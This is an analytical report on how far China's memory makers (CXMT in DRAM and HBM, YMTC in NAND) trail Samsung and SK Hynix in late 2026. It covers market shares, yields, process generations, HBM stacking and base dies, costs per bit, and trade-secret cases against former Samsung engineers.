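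The price difference of 5–10% also points to a small gap in quality. 백 and 안 attribute the price difference to product mix, because the leaders sell more server memory, which costs more than consumer memory. LPDDR fell from 83% of CXMT's revenue in 2024 to 66% in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, CXMT earned more from servers than from mobile devices for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). Server customers test memory for a long time before they rely on it, so these sales are better evidence of reliability than a trade show demonstration.

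CXMT is further behind in its manufacturing process. The industry names recent DRAM processes 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, each of which fits more memory cells on a wafer than the one before. In July, 백 and 안 estimated that CXMT made most of its DRAM on its fourth-generation process, which is comparable to 1z. Its fifth generation is comparable to 1a. Samsung and SK Hynix have since moved on to 1b and 1c.

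A company can meet the DDR5 standard with an older process if it accepts larger dies and fewer of them per wafer. This is how CXMT's products can be only a couple of years behind even though each of its wafers yields much less memory. Patel and colleagues judged its DDR5 to be about that far behind in 2025. Customers see little of the difference in yield, and CXMT can afford the higher cost per chip during a shortage.

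CXMT's fifth-generation process entered mass production in the autumn. According to Chen, CXMT claims that the process produces at least 50% more chips per wafer than the fourth generation. If the claim is correct and each chip holds as much data as before, switching fully to the new process would raise CXMT's bits per wafer from a little under 60% of the Korean firms' current level to about 85%.

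### NAND flash

YMTC is closer to the Korean firms than CXMT is, at least in volume. Chen, citing Counterpoint, puts YMTC's share of NAND shipments at 16.5% in the second quarter of 2026, third in the world and ahead of Kioxia of Japan. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 메모리 반도체 역습…2027년 글로벌 공급 판도 흔든다*, also cites Counterpoint and ranks YMTC third, but puts its share of bits at 14%. The two articles may be using different versions of the data.

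YMTC's share of revenue is lower. TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out YMTC, which had not yet listed, but its figures imply an upper limit on YMTC's share. Samsung's $23.1 billion was 29.3% of the market, so the market was worth about $78.7 billion. The five listed brands earned $68.9 billion of that, which leaves 12.5% for YMTC and all other producers combined.

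| | YMTC | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share, second quarter | 12.5% at most | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| Wafers per month, September estimate | 160,000–170,000 | 390,000 | 250,000 |
| Wafers per month, estimate for the fourth quarter | 200,000 | 310,000 | 230,000 |
| Most layers in production | 267 | more than 420 | 321 |
| Share of data-center drives, second quarter | below fifth place | 35.1% | 21.1% |

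The SK Hynix revenue figure includes its subsidiary Solidigm. That may explain why *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) described YMTC as approaching SK Hynix in revenue share, even though TrendForce's numbers put the two companies at least five and a half percentage points apart.

YMTC has at least 14% of the flash bits and at most 12.5% of the revenue, so it must be selling its flash for at least a tenth less than the average price. One reason is that it sells few of the solid-state drives that AI data centers buy, which have to be faster and more reliable than the drives in laptops. *중 낸드, 글로벌 1위 되기 어려운 이유* (장, 2026) reports that even Huawei, the largest Chinese customer for such drives, finds it hard to rely on YMTC alone. YMTC has still profited from the shortage. Its net profit in the first quarter of 2026 was 33.4 billion yuan, more than twice what it earned in all of 2025.

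The two capacity estimates in the table disagree about Samsung as well as YMTC. 장 collected the September figures from the industry, and 김 took the others from a November report by Hana Securities. YMTC's higher figure in the later estimate could reflect its third factory in Wuhan, which was due to start around the end of the year. Samsung is unlikely to have lost capacity for 80,000 wafers a month in one autumn, so the sources probably count its production lines differently. Samsung has 2.4 times YMTC's capacity by the September estimate and 1.6 times by the November one.

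Both sources agree that the Korean firms have hardly added any NAND capacity. They have been converting existing lines to newer products, which hold more bits per wafer because they stack memory cells in more layers. Samsung's total capacity has fallen from more than 500,000 wafers a month as it closed old lines. YMTC has reached 267 layers. SK Hynix began selling 321-layer flash in 2025, and Samsung started making flash with more than 420 layers in August 2026, so far in small quantities. Choi Jeong-dong of the analysis firm TechInsights told 장 that YMTC could join the leaders in the number of wafers it makes while still producing less memory than they do.

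Layer records only describe a company's most advanced product. Li reports that YMTC's production has a more advanced mix of layers than SK Hynix's, presumably because SK Hynix still runs more old lines. On that evidence, YMTC's best product is about one generation behind SK Hynix's, but its overall production may be level or slightly ahead.

YMTC was early in one technique, wafer bonding. Its Xtacking design, introduced in 2018, puts the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then bonds the two. Samsung has licensed YMTC's patents for this kind of bonding, according to Korean press reports that Chen cites.

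### Korean factories in China

All of these figures go by who owns the factory. Counting by location gives a different result, because Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes NAND flash in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. Both companies have kept investing in their Chinese flash plants. Samsung has used Xi'an, along with Pyeongtaek in South Korea, for its conversions to the newest flash, and SK Hynix has begun equipping a second Dalian factory for another 30,000 wafers a month.

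The effect could be very large in NAND. On the September estimates, Samsung and SK Hynix together start 640,000 NAND wafers a month worldwide, and YMTC starts about 165,000, or 26% as many. If the Korean firms start more than 26% of their NAND wafers in Xi'an and Dalian, they make more of them in China than YMTC does.

Counting capacity by location instead of ownership subtracts the wafers that the Korean firms make in China from the Korean total and adds them to the Chinese total. By ownership, the two Korean firms have 3.9 times YMTC's capacity. If exactly a quarter of their wafers came from China, the count by location would be 480,000 wafers a month for Korea and 325,000 for China, a ratio of 1.5.

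SK Hynix also has a plant in Chongqing that packages finished dies. This complicates the count further, because trade statistics can record a chip as a Chinese export even if its silicon came from South Korea. 권 reports that SK Hynix is considering selling a stake in the plant to help pay for new factories in South Korea.

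## How far behind are they in high-bandwidth memory?

At the end of 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix are selling HBM4 in large quantities, while CXMT has only just started to make HBM3E, the previous generation, and its output is still tiny. CXMT loses most of its HBM3E to defects, and the stacks that work seem to perform more like HBM3.

| End of 2026 | Samsung and SK Hynix | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Newest generation in production | HBM4 | HBM3E |
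| Dies per stack | 12 in recent HBM3E, up to 16 under the HBM4 standard | 8 |
| Bandwidth per stack | 2,560 GB/s or more (HBM4) | Probably 819 to 1,020 GB/s |
| Yield of HBM3E | About 70% | 20–40% |
| Share of HBM revenue, second quarter | 83% together | Too small to measure |
| Customers | Nvidia and other American chip designers | Chinese designers, some still testing samples |

### Samsung and SK Hynix

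SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). These rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so CXMT's share must have been close to zero, even though it had about a tenth of all DRAM revenue. Most of the HBM revenue came from HBM3E.

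Samsung has gained ground since then with HBM4. On its third-quarter earnings call on October 29, the company told investors that HBM4 revenue had more than tripled since the previous quarter and made up 60% of its HBM revenue, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

For every $100 of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter, $60 came from HBM4 and $40 from older generations. HBM4 revenue had more than tripled from the second quarter, when it was less than $20 on the same scale. Assuming older generations brought in at least as much in the second quarter as in the third, HBM4 rose from less than a third of Samsung's HBM revenue to 60% in one quarter.

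In the second half of the year, Samsung aimed to raise its share of the HBM market to match its share of the whole DRAM market, and it believes it did so in the third quarter. Counterpoint put its DRAM share at 38%, so matching that would mean a gain of about five points in HBM. If all five came from SK Hynix, the HBM gap between the two companies shrank from 17 points to 7.

Counterpoint expects Samsung to retake first place in HBM in 2027. Hwang Min-sung, a research director there, told 박 that SK Hynix had led in HBM3E but its growth had slowed, while customers were responding well to Samsung's HBM4.

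Nvidia is the most important customer in this contest, and its Rubin chips use HBM4. HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) links to an October report that Nvidia had also qualified Samsung's HBM4E, the next step after HBM4. Qualification means a customer has tested a part and approved it for use. It doesn't show how much Nvidia will buy from Samsung or whether SK Hynix will supply more.

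Samsung has already sold all the HBM it plans to make in 2027, at the prices it wanted, and customers are asking for more. It plans to start volume production of HBM4E in the first half of that year. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that Samsung's chip business made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter.

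Both Korean companies have also made their HBM4 faster than the standard requires. The standard calls for 8 gigabits per second on each of 2,048 data wires. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, reported that SK Hynix and Samsung had reached 10 gigabits or more, which gives each stack a bandwidth of at least:

2,048 × 10 ÷ 8 = 2,560 GB/s

Micron was slower, at 9 gigabits. Zakaria attributes the difference to the base die, the bottom layer of the stack, which routes signals in and out. Micron made its base die on a memory process, while the Korean companies used processes designed for logic chips. Samsung used a 4-nanometre process and told investors that the base die's yield was as high as its contract chipmaking business had ever achieved so early in production.

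### CXMT's path to HBM3E

In late 2025, CXMT was still making HBM2, more than two generations behind the leaders by Zakaria's count. But DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners and planned large-scale production for 2026. In early 2026, Wccftech reported that CXMT would devote a large part of its DRAM production to HBM3.

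That did not happen on schedule. An industry source quoted by Wccftech said the date for volume production "keeps being pushed back" and that production in 2026 looked unlikely. CXMT seems to have moved on to HBM3E without ever making HBM3 in volume.

CXMT began trial production of HBM3E in August, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). Chipmakers call this stage risk production because the factory makes the part before fully proving the process. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities.

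Two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were testing the memory with their processors. They could use it in products as early as 2027 if the tests go well. The Investor noted that neither CXMT nor the two designers had confirmed any of this publicly.

On October 28, Reuters cited two people familiar with the plans as saying that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. They said CXMT had made a standard version and an updated one meant to improve the yield.

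Starting production with such a low yield is expensive, but Chinese AI chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. According to Reuters, they have increasingly sought foreign HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. Chinese designers may therefore accept domestic memory that costs more than the Korean equivalent and performs worse.

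Morgan Stanley believes that volume production began in November. 장 (2026) relays this in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* from Chinese media reports of the bank's December 5 note. But on November 25, Downing (2026) judged in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

Both can be right, since a production line that started in November would have delivered very little by November 25, and Reuters' source had spoken only of limited production. CXMT also lacks some of the packaging capacity it planned. Its 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai was due to open in mid-2026, but 장 reports that the opening has slipped to the end of the year.

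### How much HBM does China make?

Such a late start almost rules out the forecast behind the "70 times" figure, that CXMT would make 2.2 million 24 GB stacks in 2026. CXMT would have to make nearly all of them in November and December, at about 1.1 million a month. TrendForce's forecast for the whole world works out to about 13 million stacks of that size a month, so CXMT would have to supply 8% of the world's HBM from the moment it started. The gap for 2026 is therefore probably much wider than 70 to 1, unless another Chinese company makes a lot of HBM.

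The main reason for doubt is Huawei, which ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, as Downing notes. CXMT is a possible supplier, since it sent Huawei HBM3 samples in 2025. But Huawei also has a stockpile of Samsung HBM from before the export controls, and Wccftech described that stockpile in early 2026 as Huawei's main source. If a Chinese factory makes the dies in Huawei's HBM, China may be producing more HBM than CXMT's schedule suggests, but dies from the stockpile add nothing to China's output.

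Total bandwidth is not enough to judge how advanced Huawei's memory is, because it also depends on the number of stacks. The Ascend 950DT's 4 TB/s could come from four stacks at 1 TB/s each, which would be faster than the HBM3 standard, or from eight at 0.5 TB/s each, a little more than HBM2E provides. Some of Huawei's memory may not even be HBM in the usual sense, since the 950PR's seems closer to LPDDR.

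YMTC and XMC, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, have also been developing HBM3. Early in 2026, Tom's Hardware had "little doubt" that CXMT and XMC/YMTC could reach volume production in 2026 or 2027. YMTC's experience in bonding flash wafers could help, because HBM also depends on joining layers of silicon. But in November, Downing judged that no Chinese maker, including YMTC and XMC, had reached volume production.

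JCET, a Chinese chip packaging company, has designed an HBM3E product with a bandwidth of 960 GB/s per stack. Wccftech reports that JCET lacks the factories to make the product and would have to rely on another manufacturer. A new HBM design from a Chinese company therefore may not add to supply.

### Yield

Reuters' two sources put the yield of CXMT's HBM3E at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026) reports that the lower yield raises CXMT's manufacturing costs.

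HardverFokusz.hu gives a yield of 30% for making CXMT's dies and 70% for the later steps, chiefly stacking. Multiplying the two gives the overall yield:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, or 21%

Suppose CXMT makes 800 dies, enough for 100 stacks of eight. Only 240 work, which is enough for 30 stacks, and 21 of those stacks work. A manufacturer with an overall yield of 70% would get 70 working stacks from the same 800 dies, or 3.3 times as many. If both companies spent the same amount on those dies and stacks, each working stack would cost CXMT 3.3 times as much.

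The yields for the two separate stages are less certain than the overall yield, because HardverFokusz.hu credits Reuters for its story but the Reuters report gives only the overall range. If the separate figures are right, making the dies is a bigger problem for CXMT than stacking them. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield to only 30%, while perfect dies would raise it to 70%. Tom's Hardware had expected the opposite at the start of the year, warning that stacking and assembly could limit Chinese supply even if the dies were good.

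More recent estimates differ. Morgan Stanley put the yield at about 40% in its December note, two days after another bank, Nomura, put it at about 25%. Nomura's figure is for stacks that have passed their final test, and Morgan Stanley may have measured an earlier stage. If 40% of the dies worked and 70% of the stacks made from them passed, the overall yield would be 28%, close to Nomura's estimate. Until we know what Morgan Stanley counted, we can't conclude that CXMT's yield has improved since October.

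A low yield is normal at this stage. Zakaria cited experts who expected CXMT's yield for the easier HBM3 to stay below 40% until the second half of 2026. 장, citing the Chinese technology site 快科技 (Kuai Keji), mentions reports that Samsung's and SK Hynix's HBM3E yields were only 10–20% when they began volume production in 2024. The two companies do not publish their yields, so both the early figures and the 70% that the industry now attributes to them are uncertain. But if the reports are correct, CXMT has started with a yield at least as high as theirs was.

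### Is CXMT's HBM3E really HBM3E?

HBM3E is the name of a standard, and parts sold under that name can perform differently. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* lists the usual specifications as 1,024 data wires, up to 1,228 GB/s of bandwidth, and 24 GB in a stack of eight dies or 36 GB in a stack of 12. CXMT had not published its own specifications. HardverFokusz.hu reports that CXMT stacks eight dies, which would give 24 GB if each die holds the usual 24 gigabits.

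One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E in tests. This is the only original source for the claim, which 장 and HardverFokusz.hu both repeat from Reuters. Reuters does not specify whether "performance" means bandwidth, power use or something else. CXMT did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The claim is plausible, though. In 2025 Zakaria judged that CXMT's manufacturing process was good enough for dies up to HBM3 but not beyond. JCET's target of 960 GB/s is also well below the maximum for HBM3E, which suggests that CXMT may not be the only Chinese company to fall short of it.

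If the source meant that CXMT's part is closer to HBM3 in bandwidth, the part must deliver less than about 1,020 GB/s, the midpoint between HBM3's maximum of 819 GB/s and HBM3E's of 1,228 GB/s. A Korean HBM4 stack delivers at least 2.5 times as much. Matching the roughly 20.5 TB/s of eight HBM4 stacks would take at least 20 CXMT stacks, far more than fit around the processor in today's chips.

### One generation, or three to five years

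Published estimates of how far CXMT lags in HBM vary widely, partly because its products changed so much within a year and partly because the estimates measure different things.

| Source | Date | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | September 2025 | 2 years | Expected start of HBM3E volume production |
| DIGITIMES | October 2025 | 3–4 years | Overall position, when CXMT was sending out HBM3 samples |
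| Zakaria | Late 2025 | More than two generations | Products in production (HBM2 at CXMT) |
| 신 | September 2026 | One generation | Newest product in production |
| 신 | September 2026 | 3–5 years | Skill in volume production, including yield and performance |
| Reuters | October 2026 | At least one generation | Commercial production |
| 장, citing Kuai Keji | December 2026 | About 2 years | Development of HBM3E, with yield and technology gaps noted separately |

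The earliest estimate has held up fairly well. Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* cites a SemiAnalysis forecast, reported by the Korean outlet Business Post, that CXMT might start volume production of HBM3E in 2026. If Morgan Stanley is right about November, the forecast was correct, although the quantities are still small. Grunewald and Akula's February 2026 estimate of a ten-year gap is already out of date because it referred to the HBM2 that CXMT was making then.

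*턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026) gives the lag in both generations and years. The two measures are roughly consistent. HBM3E dates from 2023 and HBM4 from 2026, so one generation is about three years, the low end of the three-to-five-year range.

Specific milestones show a similar gap. CXMT began trial production of HBM3E in 2026, three years after the leaders introduced that generation. If the leaders began volume production in 2024 and CXMT in November 2026, CXMT was a little over two years behind. If its HBM3E performs like HBM3, which dates from 2022, the performance lag is about four years.

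A five-year lag is harder to derive from product dates, because the leaders' newest generation in 2021 was HBM2E, which CXMT has now passed. The estimate makes more sense if it includes the time CXMT still needs to raise its yield and output to Korean levels. That part of the lag will be measurable only when CXMT reaches a yield of about 70%.

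## Why is advanced memory hard to make?

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies, a base die underneath them, and the joints that connect them. Each DRAM die takes hundreds of manufacturing steps, and one bad die or joint can ruin a whole stack. CXMT makes its DRAM on an older process than Samsung and SK Hynix, has little experience stacking dies, and has no easy source of the advanced base dies that the best HBM4 uses.

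### The DRAM die

Smaller cells mean more bits on each wafer. If a new process makes every cell 10% narrower and 10% shorter, the same wafer holds 23% more of them:

1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9) = 1.23

The transistor in each cell shrinks more easily than the capacitor. The capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to tell a 1 from a 0, and that charge depends on the area of the capacitor's walls. Manufacturers therefore build it as a tall, thin cylinder inside a deep hole. When they make the hole narrower, they have to make it deeper to keep the same wall area. A hole 20% narrower has to be 25% deeper, so a depth of 40 times the width becomes about 62 times the width:

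40 × 1.25 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5

The ratios of actual holes have roughly followed this trend. Zakaria gives a ratio of 40 to 1 for the process called 1x, the first in the current naming scheme, and close to 60 to 1 for the most advanced processes. A hole that bends or tapers leaves a capacitor that holds too little charge or touches its neighbor.

Two tiny contacts in each cell are just as difficult to make. One connects the transistor to the wire that carries data out, and the other connects it to the capacitor. Both must touch the transistor without touching the buried wire that switches it on and off, and the room for error shrinks with every generation.

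The control circuits around the cells are also hard to shrink, because the insulation in their transistors gets so thin that current leaks through. Logic chip makers solved this years ago with a design called the high-k metal gate, which uses different materials. DRAM makers cannot simply copy the logic process, because the memory cells on the same wafer tolerate less heat. Adopting the design helped SK Hynix increase speed by 33% and cut power use by 21%. Reports in 2025 suggested that CXMT was struggling with it and losing yield. Zakaria expects CXMT to solve the problem with practice, since China can already make most of the equipment.

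Micron uses Greek letters for the processes that the Korean firms call 1a, 1b and 1c. Chips made with its latest process are 15% faster and use 20% less power than those made with the previous one.

| Process | Micron's name | Light source | Samsung and SK Hynix | CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1z | 1z | DUV is enough | Older lines | Most of its output in mid-2026 |
| 1a | 1α | DUV is enough | Older lines | In mass production since autumn 2026 |
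| 1b | 1β | DUV is enough, with repeated patterning | In production | Not yet |
| 1c | 1γ | Micron uses EUV for one layer | In production | Not yet |

CXMT's newest process is therefore one or two generations behind, and the process that made most of its chips in mid-2026 is two or three behind. *Korea's memory fortress under pressure as China advances* (Jo, 2026) reports that the National Academy of Engineering of Korea also placed Chinese firms mainly at 1z in December 2025. Korean experts estimated this gap at two to three years.

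### Printing with DUV and EUV

To print a pattern, a lithography machine shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres, which lets them print much finer lines. The best DUV machines can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure, but advanced DRAM needs lines less than half that distance apart.

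Manufacturers get around this limit by using each printed line as a mould. They coat its sides with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two walls 40 nanometres apart. Repeating the process on the walls reduces the spacing to 20 nanometres. This technique, self-aligned quadruple patterning, suits memory because a DRAM die consists mostly of the same few shapes repeated billions of times.

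Each round adds coating and etching steps, any of which can introduce errors. If the film is slightly too thick, the gaps between the walls become uneven. The factory also has to cut the walls into separate pieces with further exposures, which must line up with the earlier pattern. According to AI Frontiers, this approach causes more defects and slows production.

An EUV exposure costs more, but it replaces many of these steps. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV raises the yield of advanced DRAM by 3–5% and cuts the number of process steps by 20–30%. By those estimates, a factory without EUV needs 25–43% more steps to make the same chip, so it needs more machines or makes fewer wafers.

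Micron used DUV up to 1β, and Zakaria thinks CXMT can probably do the same. Beyond that, he expects production without EUV to be impossible or to have a terrible yield. The estimates he cites don't quite support such a sharp break. A yield loss of 3–5% would be easy to bear in a shortage, and Micron uses EUV for only one layer of 1γ, so going beyond 1β with DUV could be possible but more expensive. The loss would presumably grow as the patterns became finer, but nobody has published a figure for 1γ made entirely with DUV.

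### Building the stack

To connect the dies vertically, the factory etches thousands of holes, called through-silicon vias, into each die. The holes are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep. The factory coats the inside of each hole and then fills it with copper.

The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds it down from the back until the copper shows through. This thins an HBM wafer from the normal 775 micrometres or so to around 50. At that thickness, dies crack easily and tend to curl. The factory cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and stacks the good ones on a base die. It tests the finished stack before sending it to the company that assembles the AI chip.

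The vias are probably not holding CXMT back. AMEC, a Chinese equipment maker, advertises a machine that can etch vias as narrow as 1 micrometre, which is narrower than current HBM needs. The advertised figure may be exaggerated, and Tom's Hardware could not establish whether CXMT had qualified the new Chinese stacking tools for mass production.

Joining the dies is harder. In current HBM, tiny solder bumps carry signals from one die to the next, and a filler between the dies holds the stack together and conducts heat away. Samsung and SK Hynix use different methods to join the dies.

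Samsung and Micron put a film on each die, then press the die onto the stack while heating it. The film softens and fills the gap between the dies while the solder melts. The pressure helps keep thin dies flat, but repeating the process for every layer is slow.

SK Hynix places all the dies first, then heats the whole stack at once to melt the solder. It then fills the gaps with moulded underfill, a liquid epoxy compound that hardens. This is faster, and the compound conducts heat better than the film. Heat matters a great deal because memory faults are the most common cause of failure in AI chips, according to Zakaria. But the dies warp more easily because nothing presses on them, so SK Hynix had to add a temporary bonding step to control the warping.

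CXMT has reportedly chosen SK Hynix's method for HBM3 and later generations. It cannot buy SK Hynix's compound, because the Japanese supplier, NAMICS, developed it with SK Hynix over several years and does not sell it to other memory makers. Chinese reports name Huahai Chengke as CXMT's supplier, though neither company has confirmed it. Zakaria expects CXMT and its supplier to need years to tune the material, but thinks the choice is good in the long run.

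### Hybrid bonding

Stacking more dies leaves less room for solder between them, because the HBM standard limits the height of the whole stack. Sixteen dies, each 50 micrometres thick, already take up 0.8 millimetres. Hybrid bonding removes the solder bumps and joins the copper pads on one die directly to those on the next. This makes the stack shorter, cuts power use and fits far more connections into the same area. The surfaces have to be almost perfectly flat and clean, because a single particle can leave a gap between two dies.

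SemiAnalysis reported that SK Hynix had considered hybrid bonding for HBM4 alongside the solder methods. Tom's Hardware describes the industry as moving steadily toward hybrid bonding as stacks get taller.

YMTC's experience with bonded flash wafers may give China an advantage here, since the Korean academy's report judged its hybrid bonding more advanced than that of Korean firms. But YMTC bonds only two wafers together, while an HBM stack has eight or more memory layers. Bonding whole wafers also gives the factory no chance to leave out bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each of eight wafers worked, only 43% of the stacks would contain eight good ones:

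0.9⁸ = 0.43

HBM makers can avoid this loss by bonding tested dies one at a time, but that requires different machines and very precise placement. YMTC's experience with surfaces and alignment would carry over better than its production lines.

### How yield falls as stacks grow

Even without bad dies, small bonding losses add up. If each bonding step succeeds with the same probability, and a failure at any layer ruins the stack, the share of stacks that survive is:

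success rate per step ^ number of layers

| Success rate per bonding step | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

If a manufacturer adds each layer successfully 99% of the time, going from 8 to 16 layers loses it only seven more stacks in every hundred. At 95%, it loses 22 more, and each failed stack wastes twice as many dies. Out of 1,000 good dies, a manufacturer at the 95% rate could sell about 660 in 8-layer stacks but only 440 in 16-layer stacks.

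This gives CXMT a good reason to start with eight dies. If 70% of its stacks survive assembly, as HardverFokusz.hu reported, its average success rate per layer is about 95.6%. At that rate, 59% of 12-layer stacks and 49% of 16-layer stacks would survive.

The formula is a rough guide because it assumes each layer fails independently. SK Hynix heats all the joints together, so one bad heating cycle can damage several at once. Testing also misses some faults. If bonding succeeds 99% of the time but 1% of the dies that passed testing are bad, 79% of 12-layer stacks work instead of 89%.

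### The base die

Every signal between the processor and the memory stack passes through the base die, so the base die limits the stack's bandwidth however fast the DRAM is. Up to HBM3E, memory makers could build the base die on their own DRAM processes. HBM4 has twice as many data wires, and each must run fast without overheating the stack.

DRAM processes are poorly suited to making HBM base dies. Their transistors are slower because they have to leak very little for the memory cells to keep their charge. Transistors made on a logic process switch faster and use less power. This is why the Korean firms' HBM4, which uses logic base dies, is faster than Micron's. Micron has hired TSMC to make a logic base die for HBM4E.

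Nvidia plans to go further with a custom base die that takes over some of the memory control from the processor. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims this will provide 30% more bandwidth than HBM4E, use 15% less power, and free up 25% more of the compute die's area for other work.

CXMT could copy Micron and use a DRAM process. At Micron's 9 gigabits per second on each wire, an HBM4 stack would deliver:

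2,048 × 9 ÷ 8 = 2,304 GB/s

That is 10% less than the 2,560 GB/s of a stack running at 10 gigabits, but 88% more than the fastest standard HBM3E. Even an inferior HBM4 would be a large improvement on anything CXMT makes now.

Another option is to make the base die with a cheaper logic process. The leading memory makers offer HBM4 with 12-nanometre base dies and with base dies at 5 nanometres or below. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips, so China should be able to make a 12-nanometre base die. A finer base die made by SMIC would compete with Huawei's processors for production lines. Zakaria thinks export controls would probably allow CXMT to order base dies from TSMC, but experts told him that TSMC might refuse for political reasons.

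### Which part stops China at which generation?

Zakaria combines these constraints into a forecast that assumes export controls stay as they were in late 2025.

| Generation | DRAM dies | Base die | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 1z is good enough | DRAM process is good enough | Slow start while yields improve |
| HBM3E | Need a process beyond 1z, possible with DUV | DRAM process is good enough | Same |
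| HBM4 | Possible with DUV at 1β | Works, but with less bandwidth or higher power use | No lasting obstacle |
| HBM4E and later | Very difficult without EUV | Very difficult without advanced logic | No lasting obstacle |

On this analysis, China can make a weaker form of HBM4 but then faces two obstacles at once. CXMT started making HBM3E around when its 1a-class process entered mass production, but nobody has reported which process it uses for the dies. If it still uses 1z, that could explain why its HBM3E seems to perform like HBM3.

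None of the hard limits in the table explains why CXMT still throws away most of the HBM3E it makes, though, since HBM3E needs neither EUV nor a logic base die. Jo's account fits better. Jo attributes Korea's lead in HBM mainly to precise stacking, heat control and stable yields, which Korean firms improved over years of work with AI chip designers.

### What a bit costs

An older process also makes ordinary DRAM more expensive to produce. Rolf Bulk of the research firm Futurum estimates that CXMT spends 20–30% more per bit than SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron (cited in Ang, 2026, *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready*). Bulk puts CXMT two to three generations behind, which matches the process it uses for most of its chips.

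Bulk's estimate is lower than the difference in output per wafer would suggest. Samsung and SK Hynix seem to get about 1.75 times as many bits from each wafer, so CXMT would spend 75% more per bit if its wafers cost the same to process. For Bulk's estimate to be right, a CXMT wafer has to cost 26–31% less to process. That is possible, because older processes have fewer steps and CXMT has no EUV machines to pay for. The 1.75 figure is also only approximate.

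The extra cost hardly mattered in 2026. In the third quarter, CXMT spent 10.5 yuan to make every 100 yuan of memory it sold, a gross margin of almost 90%. A rival with costs 20% lower would have spent 8.4 yuan, a difference of only 2.1 yuan.

CXMT's higher costs would matter a lot if prices collapsed. If the Korean firms had to spend 80 yuan to make chips that sold for 100 yuan, they would still have a gross margin of 20%, while CXMT would spend the full 100 yuan and make no gross profit.

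### Experience and staff

Much of the knowledge needed to make DRAM is in the settings of the machines and the habits of the people who run them. One Samsung process has a recipe of about 600 steps. If a process had 615 steps and each left 99.9% of the dies undamaged, only 54% would survive, compared with 94% if each step left 99.99% undamaged. Engineers find such small improvements by running wafers, measuring the defects and changing the settings, which takes time even with the right equipment. Shim Dae-yong, who spent 26 years in SK Hynix's DRAM business, told Jo that money alone cannot buy mastery of chipmaking.

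CXMT shortened the process by hiring people who already had that experience. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports that CXMT offered Samsung engineers at least twice their previous salaries after tax. Some received guarantees of up to 3 billion won, or about $2.3 million. Hiring a rival's engineers is legal, but Korean prosecutors accuse several of these engineers of bringing Samsung's secrets with them.

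The cases concern an 18-nanometre DRAM process that Samsung completed in 2016. Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) on it, according to 박 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까*. The most important document is the process recipe plan, which lists each step with its equipment and settings.

| Person | Role at CXMT | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon | Planned equipment spending | Convicted; an appeal court set the sentence at five years in October 2026 |
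| Kim | First head of development | Sentenced to six years on appeal, but the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 |
| Yang and two colleagues | Second development team | Charged in October 2025; no verdict reported by late September 2026 |
| Park | Process design engineer | In hiding in China, with an Interpol notice for his arrest |

Jeon worked at Samsung for 28 years. In April 2026 a Seoul court found that he had joined in using Samsung technology that he knew had been leaked, and sentenced him to seven years. 이 (2026) reports in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* that the appeal court reduced the sentence to five years on October 22. The appeal court found that Jeon had gathered information on equipment spending but had not worked directly on development, and it gave him credit for testifying in the other cases. Both sides then had a week to appeal to the Supreme Court.

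In Kim's case, the Supreme Court objected that the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring the secrets, using them and passing them to others, but it did not acquit Kim.

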